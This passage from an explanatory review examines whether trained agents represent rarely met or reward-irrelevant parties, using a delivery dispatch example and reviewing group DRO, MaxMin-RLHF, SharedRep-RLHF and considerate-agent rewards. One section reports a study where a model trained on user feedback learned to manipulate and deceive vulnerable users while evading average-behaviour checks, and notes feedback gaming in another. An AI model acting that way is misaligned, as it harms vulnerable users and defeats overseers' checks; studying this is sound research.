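The experiment with landmarks fits the idea that usefulness matters more than frequency, but Matiisen and colleagues never varied how much a partner mattered to the reward. Shuffling made tracking partners more useful, but it also gave the agents more varied training data, which alone could have helped them cope with strangers. The probe was uninformative for the agents with fixed roles, so they may have represented the strangers' destinations without using them.

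### When knowing a partner can change a decision

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) comes closest to supplying this control. Its agents play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn a joint reward for each soup they deliver. The two jobs are preparing ingredients and serving the soup. Partners differ in how fast they do each job, and the agent can learn this only from experience. It has a recurrent network, which carries memory from one moment to the next.

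In the main condition, the agent trained with many partners and decided which job each partner did at any moment. One comparison agent trained with only one partner, and another met the full range of partners but could not assign their jobs. All three agents then worked with 46 partners, and probes were trained to read the partners' speeds from the agents' memories.

| Did partners vary in training? | Could the agent assign jobs? | How well probes read a partner's speed |
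|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Best |
| No, it had one partner | Yes | Less well |
| Yes | No | Worst |

An agent that had met many kinds of partners but could not act on what it learned represented partners' abilities less well than an agent that had met only one. This suggests that exposure is not what matters most.

The agent's information about its partners was weaker but not gone. In all three conditions, probes started at chance and improved as the agent spent time with a partner. Some of this may be a by-product of memory, since a slow cook leaves the kitchen in a different state from a fast one, and a recurrent network can retain traces of that difference even if they aren't useful. The researchers compared their probes with probes trained on random numbers, but probes on an untrained network would have shown how much information memory picks up without any learning.

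Knowing a partner's speed was presumably still of some use when the agent could not assign jobs, because the agent could take over work that the partner did slowly. Being able to assign jobs also changes what the agent experiences. If it gives fast servers more time serving, its memory of those assignments will contain some information about their speed. The difference between the conditions may therefore partly reflect what the agents did rather than how richly they modeled their partners.

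According to the paper's appendix, the researchers had to limit how fast the agent could act, because a faster agent had less need to model its partner and settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner's abilities. A more capable agent may have less reason to model someone because it depends on that person less. For example, a delivery firm with twice as many couriers as it needs can keep its ratings high without knowing which of them are exhausted. The appendix reports no probe results for the faster agents, so they may have kept information about their partners without using it.

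Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents that could observe only their own position, the kitchen square they occupied, and whatever they were holding. After training with varied partners, these "blind" agents delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode with new partners. Agents that had trained with one partner delivered 5.8, and agents without memory delivered 1.08. An agent can apparently adapt to someone it cannot see if that person's behavior affects what happens to the agent. A resident who wakes up and doesn't complain does not affect what happens to the dispatch agent.

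The experiment varies whether knowing about a partner can improve a decision, but the partner helps earn the reward in every condition. No published study seems to vary how much a party affects the reward while holding the frequency of encounters constant, and then probe the agent for a model of that party.

### When the incentive is not enough

An agent may fail to use valuable information about another party even when it meets that party all the time. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game based on experiments with chimpanzees. A subordinate agent that eats a piece of food gains 1,000 points if a dominant agent can't see the food and loses 1,000 points if the dominant agent can. The dominant agent is present in every episode, and its line of sight determines whether the largest possible reward is positive or negative.

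The researchers trained four versions of the subordinate agent. Each version saw the world either relative to its own position and direction or as a fixed map, and its moves were either relative ("forward") or absolute ("north"). Only the version with a relative view and relative moves learned the task well. It ate 93% of the food it should have eaten and avoided 99% of the food it should have left alone.

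Yet a linear probe could reliably read whether the dominant agent saw the food in three of the four versions, so at least two versions contained this information and still did poorly. Labash and colleagues suggest that these versions had trouble turning what they observed into the right movements. An agent that sees food straight ahead but can only choose among north, south, east and west has to work out which way it is facing. So "kept but unused" does not always mean that a party was unimportant to the reward, because the agent may be bad at acting on what it represents.

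In other cases, agents never learn to infer other agents' goals, even when doing so would help them. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a game in which two agents collect colored coins. Each has a goal color that the other can't see, and both earn more if they take both goals into account. The standard agents learned to pursue their own goals but not to use their partner's. The paper's method had each agent use its own policy to infer its partner's goal, and did better. Difficulties like this are one reason some researchers train agents directly to predict what others believe or want.

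These networks were small and had to learn about other agents from scratch. An agent built on a language model already knows about people, so reward may only need to shape when it uses that knowledge.

### Two percent of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* shows that language models can learn to single out vulnerable users even when they make up only 2% of all users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained it on this feedback, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

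In the therapy-like setting, users described a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs or stealing. Most seemed independent and rewarded good advice, but the vulnerable ones seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded it for encouraging the urge. The chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users even when the prompts did not state that they were gullible, and the effect showed little sign of fading when they made up less than 2% of users.

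A hypothetical example shows why being rare did not protect vulnerable users. Suppose good advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable users, while harmful encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable users.

| What the model does | Thumbs-up from ordinary users | Thumbs-up from vulnerable users | Average if 2% are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
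| Gives everyone good advice | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Telling the two groups apart raises the average share of positive feedback by only 1.2 percentage points, so by that measure the vulnerable users have little reward relevance. But it triples the share in conversations with them. The model can make this gain without giving anyone else worse answers, as long as the conversation reveals which group the user belongs to. The same condition would let a reward model learn an exception for streets where people are asleep, but here it works against the rare party.

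Without such cues, the model could not have targeted anyone. The researchers point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate its answers, so it can exploit weaknesses that annotators share but not those of a particular person.

The experiment shows that reward can teach a model to act on a distinction that matters in only one conversation in 50. Llama had presumably learned about gullible people in earlier training, and the experiment measured its answers and written reasoning but not its activations, so the result does not show that reward created a new representation of such people. The model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity did not change, which suggests that a check of its average behavior could miss the problem.

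The users were also simulated, whereas *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained models on the reactions of real users. It found that positive feedback rose significantly in live tests, but also reports that the training created ways to game the feedback. A higher average also doesn't show whether a model has singled anyone out.

### How people ration their attention

Economists have found a similar pattern in people, who must also decide whom to learn about. *Attention Discrimination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2014) begins with a model of someone who must accept or reject an applicant. This person believes quality within the applicant's group follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and accepts anyone whose expected quality is above a threshold R. Reading about the applicant takes effort but makes the estimate more precise.

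Reading is worthwhile only if it might change the decision, and this becomes less likely as μ moves away from R in either direction. If reading revealed an applicant's quality exactly, its value would be

σ × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], where z = |μ − R|/σ

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. This is reward relevance applied to a single decision. It equals 0.40σ when the group's mean is at the threshold, 0.083σ when it is one standard deviation away, and only 0.0085σ when it is two away.

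The same prejudice should therefore have opposite effects on attention in different markets. Employers reject most applicants, so they should read more about applicants from groups they think highly of, since those are the ones they might accept. Landlords who accept most applicants should read more about applicants from groups they distrust, since those are the ones they might turn down.

To test this, the researchers answered real advertisements under invented names and recorded whether recipients clicked a link to learn more. In Germany, the link led to an error message, so the researchers could see who cared enough to write back and ask for the résumé again.

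| What the recipient did | Majority name | Minority name |
|---|---|---|
| Czech landlords opened the applicant's website | 33% | 44% (Roma), 38% (Asian) |
| Czech employers opened the résumé | 63% | 66% (Roma), 47% (Asian) |
| German employers tried to open the résumé | 81% | 75% (Turkish) |
| German employers asked for the résumé again | 31% | 19% (Turkish) |

The landlords paid more attention to applicants they were less certain about. When emails gave only the applicant's name, landlords invited 78% of majority applicants and 41% of minority applicants to a viewing. A sentence mentioning a steady job and a college degree raised invitations for minority applicants by 15 percentage points but made no difference for majority applicants.

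Attention depends on more than ethnicity. When applicants for German jobs mentioned that they had been looking for work for a year and a half, 18% of employers asked for the résumé again, compared with 27% when applicants said nothing about it.

Neither minority on its own shows a clear reversal between the Czech rental and job markets. Landlords gave significantly more attention to Roma names than to majority names, but their extra attention to Asian names could easily be chance. Employers gave significantly less attention to Asian names, but treated Roma names about the same as majority names, contrary to what the model predicts. Bartoš and colleagues also caution that renting and hiring differ in many ways besides how selective they are. For instance, landlords may expect more contact with tenants than personnel managers expect with new employees.

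Still, the size of each group doesn't easily explain the results. Roma and Asian people were minorities in both Czech markets, yet they didn't consistently receive less attention.

The model also explains how neglect can persist. The value of reading a résumé depends on what the employer already believes, and that belief may be wrong. An employer who underestimates a group reads fewer of its résumés and so has fewer chances to discover the mistake. A dispatch agent that must spend time or computation to find out who is asleep could get stuck in the same way. If it wrongly predicts that riding past bedrooms never leads to complaints, it will see no value in checking the windows.

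### Frequency and usefulness together

The table sorts the evidence by how often an agent meets a party and by whether knowing about that party would improve the agent's choices when they meet. The second criterion applies to a single encounter because average reward relevance already includes how often they meet.

| | Knowing about the party improves the agent's choices | Knowing about the party makes little or no difference |
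|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Agents often model the party. Probes found information about partners in the shuffled agents of Matiisen and colleagues, and about what the dominant agent saw in three of the four versions of Labash and colleagues. Some agents still failed to learn or use such information. | The model tends to be weaker, or the agent relies on habit. Cooks that could not assign jobs represented their partners less well in the experiment by Mon-Williams and colleagues, but some information remained. |
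| **Rare** | An agent can learn to tell the party apart if its inputs contain the necessary cues, as with the vulnerable 2% of users. With too few examples, it may not learn at all. | There is no direct test. Reward gives the agent no reason to model the party, though it may keep what it learned in pretraining or from another objective. |

There is no evidence on the case that matters most to the residents, who are rarely affected and whose complaints may not count. Researchers could train many copies of the dispatch agent in a simulator, varying how often couriers pass someone who is asleep and, separately, how many points the agent loses for a complaint, including zero. They could then probe each copy, and an untrained network for comparison, for information about who is asleep. This would show whether that information fades as encounters become rarer, as the penalty shrinks, or only when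 both happen together. Repeating the test with larger networks would show whether greater capability changes the answer.

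## Rewards and objectives that give rare parties more weight

If agents tend to model the parties that affect their reward, changing the reward should change whom they model. Some researchers propose training a model to do better for whichever group it currently serves worst, and others propose adding other people's welfare to the agent's own reward. The experiments are indirect evidence about modeling because they mostly measure how well a model treats a party, not whether it represents that party.

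### Minimizing the highest loss

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all the data. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the remedy that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds and other datasets, minimizes the highest group loss instead:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

Here L_g is group g's average loss and θ stands for the network's parameters. A group's share of the data does not appear in this objective. The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. It alternates between two updates:

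1. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Change θ to reduce the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g.

Suppose the dispatch agent's network has a loss of 0.1 for customers, 0.3 for couriers and 0.9 for residents. If the weights start equal and η is 1, the residents' weight rises from 0.33 to 0.50 after one round. It would reach 0.94 after five rounds if the losses stayed the same. In practice, training reduces the residents' loss, and the weight shifts toward the couriers once their loss is the highest.

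Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 results still show the method's drawbacks. The table also includes upweighting, a simpler method that samples every group equally often. The researchers tuned all three methods.

| Task | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary / upweighting / group DRO | Average accuracy: ordinary / upweighting / group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% / 88.0% / 91.4% | 97.0% / 95.1% / 93.5% |
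| CelebA (blond hair) | 47.8% / 83.3% / 88.9% | 94.9% / 92.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI (relations between sentences) | 66.4% / 64.8% / 77.7% | 82.8% / 81.2% / 81.4% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41. Upweighting the rare group achieved most of that gain on images but none of it on sentences, where the network apparently fitted the rare group at the expense of others.

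Group DRO produced large gains only when combined with a strong penalty on parameters or early stopping, which kept the network from fitting every training image. With standard training settings, the CelebA network fitted practically all of them, so the highest training loss was close to zero and group DRO had almost nothing to correct. Worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%.

Models also tend to do worse on new examples from small groups than on the training examples from those groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples from the group and C is a constant. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. When C was too large, the model did better on the smaller groups but worse on the larger ones.

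### The dispatch agent under two objectives

When an agent maximizes scores instead of minimizing losses, the corresponding objective is maximin, which makes the lowest group score as high as possible. Suppose the delivery firm can estimate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied each group would be with each of three policies. Customers make up 90% of the people in its data, couriers 9% and residents 1%.

| Policy | Customers | Couriers | Residents | Weighted average | Lowest score |
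|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride everywhere | 9.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.66 | 2.0 |
| Walk past bedrooms at night | 8.8 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 8.52 | 5.8 |
| Walk everywhere | 5.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 4.86 | 3.0 |

An agent that maximizes the average score rides everywhere, while one that maximizes the lowest score walks past bedrooms at night. Walking there lowers customers' and couriers' scores by 0.2 points each and raises residents' scores by 6. It would raise the average only if residents made up more than about 3.2% of the data.

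Maximin doesn't always choose what residents like best. They would prefer couriers to walk everywhere, but this would reduce the couriers' score, which is the lowest, from 5.8 to 3.0.

### MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply the maximin principle to chatbots. They first show why a single reward model serves some groups badly. The distance between its parameters and those of a group's own reward model is at least proportional to ε(1 − η), where ε measures how distinct the group's preferences are and η is now the group's share of the population. If that share falls from 20% to 1%, 1 − η rises only from 0.80 to 0.99, whereas doubling ε doubles the bound. This again suggests that conflicting preferences are a bigger problem than rarity. But this is only a lower bound, and the actual distance may depend more strongly on rarity.

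MaxMin-RLHF trains a reward model r_u for each group u and looks for the policy π that solves

max_π min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If developers don't know who belongs to which group, they start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. They retrain each model on the raters assigned to it and repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing. In each round of reinforcement learning, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy using only that group's reward.

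In the larger of two experiments, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with opposing tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices with 66.8% accuracy and the second group's with 70.4%. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 71.6% for the first group and 42.0% for the second, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model and measured how often its answers beat those of the original model. After training on a single reward model with a 10:1 majority, it won 45% to 46% of comparisons by the minority's standards. With MaxMin-RLHF, it won 56% to 60%. But the MaxMin reward models were apparently trained on equally large groups, so part of this difference comes from more balanced data. MaxMin-RLHF also had a higher win rate than a single reward model trained on equal groups,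 by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points across all six groups tested. The test had only 50 prompts, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

*MPO* (2025) argues that MaxMin-RLHF takes a lot of compute because it needs several reward models, and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues had seen instability in an earlier version of group DRO that, like MaxMin-RLHF, switched to the worst-served group at each step. Partly for this reason, they changed the weights gradually instead.

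### Sharing what groups have in common

A separate reward model for a rare group has little data to learn from. Its estimation error shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons from that group. If residents supply 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the error is about ten times as large as it would be if they supplied all 10,000.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, propose that groups share most of a reward model. Let φ(x, y) be the list of numbers a language model computes for a prompt and an answer. The reward for group u is

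r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · Bw_u

The matrix B describes K traits, such as brevity or correctness, and everyone's comparisons help to estimate it. The list w_u contains only the weights that group u gives to these traits. With GPT-2, φ has 768 numbers, so a separate model for the residents would have to learn 768 parameters from their comparisons alone. With two shared traits, the residents need only two weights of their own, which add up to 1.

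The paper's error bound depends on the total number of comparisons, not on how many come from the group. Taken literally, this can't be right, because if residents supplied no comparisons, the data would contain no information about their weights, however much everyone else contributed. Sharing reduces how much data a group must provide, but the group still has to provide some.

The experiments used simulated groups with known members. In one experiment, a small language model continued movie reviews. The majority wanted short text, while the minority cared mostly about positive text but also liked it short. In the other, a model solved math problems. Both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority detailed explanations. The table shows how often a model's answers scored higher than those of a model trained with the groups' true scores.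 Each cell lists the figure for MaxMin-RLHF first, then the one for SharedRep-RLHF.

| Minority's share | Reviews: minority | Reviews: majority | Math: minority | Math: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% → 25.3% | 26.7% → 21.3% | 19.9% → 29.7% | 1.9% → 7.3% |
| 5% | 25.2% → 26.0% | 34.3% → 15.4% | 4.9% → 25.3% | 30.4% → 9.5% |
| 10% | 28.3% → 31.8% | 40.1% → 32.0% | 11.4% → 28.9% | 4.7% → 8.2% |
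| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 30.5% → 24.9% | 10.4% → 7.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% → 31.5% | 16.5% → 26.0% | 31.7% → 22.8% | 3.2% → 8.2% |

Sharing helped the minority at every proportion in the review task. In math, it helped the minority a lot when they made up 10% or less, but hurt them at 15% and 20%. Perhaps a group that large has enough data for its own reward model, and a limited set of shared traits fits it less well. With MaxMin-RLHF, the math minority did worse at 5% than at 1%, which suggests results vary considerably between training runs.

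The majority's win rate fell in five of the nine comparisons, but its average score in the review task rose at every proportion. At 5%, for example, the score rose from 0.567 to 0.670 while the win rate fell by more than half. Whether the majority was worse off when the minority gained therefore depends on the measure.

Rare groups remained at a disadvantage even with sharing. When the minority made up 1% of the review data, its average score rose from 0.590 to 0.687, but training on the true scores gave 0.808.

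In a third test, on chatbot dialogue, the majority was the worse-off group. At a 1% minority share, sharing raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017 and lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. So the method can fail to help the worst-off group, and a maximin objective gives a rare group special protection only if its score is the lowest.

Sharing also requires the groups to have something in common. Mukherjee and colleagues built a common trait into each task and note that without one, their method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF. Residents might benefit from customers' ratings if some customers dislike loud scooters at their own door. If customers care only about speed, their ratings contain no information about how much residents value quiet.

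### Finding the worst-off group

Group DRO requires a group label for each example during training, but not when the finished network is used. Developers could instead protect against every possible reweighting of individual examples, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that this can prepare a model for implausible worst cases.

MaxMin-RLHF can infer groups from raters' choices. In the experiment with GPT-4, it sorted all the raters correctly after four rounds. But the 60 raters in training were split equally between two sharply different groups, and the researchers told the algorithm how many groups to find. A firm that asked for two groups might get customers who prefer speed and customers who prefer low prices, with the few residents divided between them. Residents who never rate anything would not be in any group.

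Even when the groups are known, noise in the estimates can make the wrong one look worst off. Suppose a policy serves ten groups equally well, and the firm estimates the average score of nine large groups with a standard error of 0.1 and that of one small group with a standard error of 1. The small group will then look worst off about 44% of the time, compared with 10% if the group were picked at random. An error in the other direction could hide a small group that is worst off. Such errors persist if the policy trains against the same reward models throughout.

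Comparisons also don't determine the level of a reward. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to all the residents' scores changes none of its predictions. But it could stop the algorithm from ever treating residents as worst off. Developers have to decide what counts as equally bad for different groups, and this decision partly determines whom the training helps.

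A single unusual group can also dominate the choice of policy. Suppose one household wakes up at any sound, and its scores for the three dispatch policies are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The maximin agent tells couriers to walk everywhere. Compared with walking only past bedrooms at night, this raises the household's score by 0.1 points but lowers customers' by 3.8 and couriers' by 2.8. Contradictory ratings can have a similar effect, because no policy will satisfy a group whose raters answer at random.

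A less extreme objective gives the most weight to the worst-off group and some weight to the others. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) mentions one such rule, the generalized Gini function. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, from the worst-off group to the best-off, the three policies score 3.1, 4.7 and 3.3, so the agent goes back to walking only past bedrooms at night.

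### Scoring each party separately

Many developers now use a language model as a judge to score answers during training. When an answer affects several people, the judge has to estimate how satisfied each person is and decide how much each one counts. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do this consistently. The study used 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, with 55 versions of each plan that differed in wording, format or order but not in content.

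In one test, the judge gave each traveler a satisfaction score and a weight. It ran without randomness and gave exact copies the same scores, but its weights changed when the presentation changed. With eight travelers, these changes shifted a plan's total by an average of 14% of the standard deviation across versions, and by 38% or more in the most affected 5% of cases. When the judge gave only an overall score, discussing the travelers in a different order could raise a plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale.

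Changes in the weights matter most when satisfaction is uneven. Suppose a judge scores residents' satisfaction at 2 and everyone else's at 9. If the residents' weight rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the total falls from 8.3 to 7.95. If everyone's satisfaction were 8, the weights would make no difference.

Still, the changing weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in scores, and most of the rest came from other parts of the judgment. Zheng and colleagues also measured weights that the judge stated, so the result is only indirect evidence about weights implicit in a single overall score.

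DecompR sets the weights before anyone sees a plan. It uses each person's requirements, preferences and conflicts with others to estimate how difficult their needs are to meet, and gives more weight to people whose needs are harder. In the paper's example, three travelers have difficulties of 5, 1 and 3 and receive weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A plan with satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 for the three travelers gets an overall score of 0.55, compared with 0.72 under equal weights. DecompR evaluates the plan separately against each traveler's needs, using tools to verify facts such as prices where possible.

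| Reward used to train a 30-billion-parameter model | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.17 | 48.11 |
| One overall score from a judge | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| DecompR | 7.07 | 49.82 |

Training on the judge's overall score made plans better for the group but less fair, while DecompR improved both. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from fixing the weights, because DecompR also changed how the system estimated satisfaction. Equal weights made scores about as stable as DecompR's weights did.

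Separate scores would let the delivery firm see a fall in residents' satisfaction that a single total might hide. Under the weighting rule, however, people could gain influence by listing more requirements, a problem the travel experiments did not test. The rule also gives no weight to anyone the request leaves out. For example, a plan for eight travelers includes a satisfaction score for each of them but doesn't count the neighbors trying to sleep next to their rental apartment.

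### Adding other people's welfare

A designer can also give the agent a direct stake in what happens to others. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term for how well other agents can do after the first agent finishes. If an action takes the agent from state s to state s′ and does not end its task, the reward is α₁r₁(s, a, s′), where r₁ is the original reward. If the action does end the task, the reward is

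α₁r₁(s, a, s′) + γα₂ Σ P(V)V(s′)

Each function V is a guess about how much future reward someone else can expect from state s′, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's welfare. Other versions use the worst-off party's welfare or penalize only losses compared with the starting state.

For agents that act at the same time, the researchers use a version that adds other agents' estimated rewards at every step. They tested it in a small grid world where two agents each have to build a box and both need the only key to the factory.

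| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent learns to do | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and the second gains 90, so a weight just above 1/90 on the second agent's points is enough to make the first return it. When an agent can prevent a large harm to another party at a small loss to itself, it needs to care only slightly about that party to do so.

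The dispatch agent is in a similar position. Suppose, as before, that one delivery in 100 passes a sleeper and that the agent loses 0.1 points by walking. Suppose also that half of all rides past a sleeper wake that person, who then loses 10 points on the same scale. An agent that knows who is asleep will walk past sleepers if its weight on residents is above 0.1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.02, even if nobody complains.

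The new term also gives the agent a reason to find out who is asleep. If complaints don't count and the agent ignores welfare, knowing this is worth nothing. With a weight of 1 on residents, an agent that doesn't know who is asleep does best by riding everywhere, which causes an average harm of 0.05 points per delivery. An agent that knows when to walk loses only 0.001, so the knowledge is worth 0.049 points per delivery.

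This solution assumes that someone can write down the residents' welfare as a function of the state. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how to obtain a realistic set of such functions. They also note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, which makes the coefficients hard to choose.

Giving one party too much weight can harm another. In one of their examples, an agent that gives a gardener a weight of 10 spends 50 points building a fence around the garden, which forces a third agent to take a longer route. An agent can easily harm someone this way if its reward has no term for them.

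These 2021 experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They were meant to illustrate the idea, which the 2024 paper restates for today's AI agents without new experiments.

### Learning from the agent's own experience

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, tried to avoid having to specify other agents' values. Their agent first learns Q(s, a), the future reward it expects for itself after taking action a in state s. It then imagines trading places with another agent and uses its own Q to estimate how good that position would be. A second network, which chooses the agent's actions, learns to predict

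β[r + γ max Q(s′, a)] + (1 − β)γ max Q(s_swap, a)

where s_swap is the next state with the two agents' positions exchanged, each maximum is over possible actions, and β is the degree of selfishness. At β = 1, the agent considers only itself.

In the main test, a robot shared a room with a cat, and a collision could harm either of them. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often. They also survived longer at first, since the cat was the only danger and harming it removed it from the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly, but eventually survived without harming the cat. In another test, a robot and a human collected batteries, and each additional battery was worth less to whoever collected it. The robot shared the batteries most equally when it gave itself and the human the same weight.

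This approach doesn't need a list of the other party's preferences, but it has to locate that party and assume that its preferences are similar to the agent's own. In the experiment, the robot received the cat's position even when the cat was out of view. The method also considered only one other agent at a time. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot might benefit from plugging itself into the wall, while a cat would not. Similarly, a dispatch agent has never slept, so it can't learn from its own rewards what being woken up is like.

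### Keeping future tasks possible

The reward in Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, does not mention other people at all. It encourages an agent to leave the world in a state from which it could still complete many other tasks. An agent that breaks a vase, for example, can no longer be asked to put flowers in it. In the basic version, the extra reward is

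r_aux(s) = βD(s) Σ F(i)V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and V_i(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete that task. β now sets the importance of future tasks, and D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. Each future task is to reach a particular state of the world, and every state is equally likely to be the goal.

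This reward can also give the agent an incentive to interfere with people. If a person is about to eat some food, any future task involving the food will soon become impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's situation with what would have happened under a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. In a deterministic world, the agent receives credit for each future task equal to the lower of the task's values in the two situations. It gains nothing by saving the food, since the person would have eaten it under the baseline. In small grid worlds, the version with a baseline avoided both unnecessary damage and this interference.

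If the baseline is that the delivery firm makes no deliveries, every person a scooter wakes counts as a departure from it. But the street is already noisy if the baseline is the firm's usual service, so the agent loses nothing by keeping it noisy.

The method also handles permanent damage better than temporary harm. Suppose a scooter wakes a resident who takes 30 steps to fall asleep again. If γ is 0.99, a task whose only goal is that the resident is asleep still has a value of 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, right after the resident wakes. Even if the scooter woke the same person every night, most of the task's value would remain each time.

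### What the methods must know about a party

| Method | What it needs | When a resident who never complains is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Labeled examples from each group | No examples show how deliveries affect the resident |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Comparisons from each group and the number of groups | The resident rates nothing |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Some comparisons from each group, known membership and shared traits | The resident rates nothing |
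| DecompR | A profile of each person | The request includes no profile of the resident |
| Considerate agents | Possible value functions for others | Nobody has written one that includes sleep |
| Empathic deep Q-learning | The other agent's position and similar rewards | The agent can't locate the resident or has no comparable experience |
| Future-task reward | A state that includes the party's condition, and a baseline | The state does not show who is asleep |

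Only the future-task reward can protect a party nobody has listed, because its tasks cover every state the agent can distinguish. But if the agent's inputs are the same for a street of sleeping residents and an empty street, no future task will distinguish them either. The other methods require someone to list the residents or the system to infer that they exist.

A language model could help with this, since it can already infer that scooters can wake people who are asleep at night. The firm could ask it to name the people a route might affect and estimate the harm to each, and add those estimates to the reward. The dispatch agent would then depend on the language model to identify everyone who matters, and errors in the model's estimates would become errors in the reward.

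## Keeping and checking a party's place in the model

A delivery firm can train its dispatch agent to keep track of residents without putting them in the reward. The firm adds a second training objective that the agent can meet only if its representation contains information about residents. The firm can then inspect the representation to see whether the information is there and whether the agent uses it.

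### Predicting what happens to a party

In auxiliary prediction, a small extra network called a head reads the agent's activations and predicts something other than the task's outcome. Training minimizes

L = L_RL + λL_aux

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, L_aux is the head's prediction error and λ is the weight on that error. The dispatch agent's head could predict whether anyone along the route will wake up in the next five minutes. Its errors also change the layers beneath it, which the policy shares, so those layers come to hold information about sleep. The task reward stays the same, and the firm can remove the head after training. If the firm stopped the error signal from reaching the shared layers, the head would be an ordinary probe, which reads information without adding any.

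According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), auxiliary tasks help most when their target matters for the main task and the agent cannot read it directly from its current observation. Residents' sleep may not matter for fast delivery, so predicting it might keep residents in the model without improving the agent's ratings.

Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* to make agents keep information about their teammates. They warn that agents trained on reward alone could overlook this information. In one test, three simulated soccer players with limited vision attacked a goal defended by a goalkeeper and one other player. Each attacker learned to predict its teammates' movements and future rewards as well as to score.

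| What the players learned to predict | Attacks that ended in a goal |
|---|---|
| Teammates' movements and rewards | 83.64% |
| Movements only | 72.97% |
| Rewards only | 19.14% |
| Neither | 8.35% |

Training on reward alone was evidently a poor way to learn even information that would have earned more reward. But the attackers shared the reward for a goal, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a party that has no effect on reward.

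The method also needs correct answers to train on. In the soccer game, a central controller observed every player and supplied those answers. The delivery firm would need to know who woke up, which complaints alone don't show.

### Predicting the whole scene

Self-supervised world models need no labels because they learn to predict the agent's own observations. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reconstruction shapes DreamerV3's representations far more than reward does. Such an agent may keep a bystander in its model simply because the bystander appears in its observations.

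Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, compared MuZero with a version that also learned to reconstruct images. They trained a separate network to redraw the game from ordinary MuZero's hidden states, without affecting the agent. In a chase game, these states contained the character's exact position at the current moment, but not five steps into the predicted future. In the version trained on reconstruction, the hidden states still contained the position at five steps.

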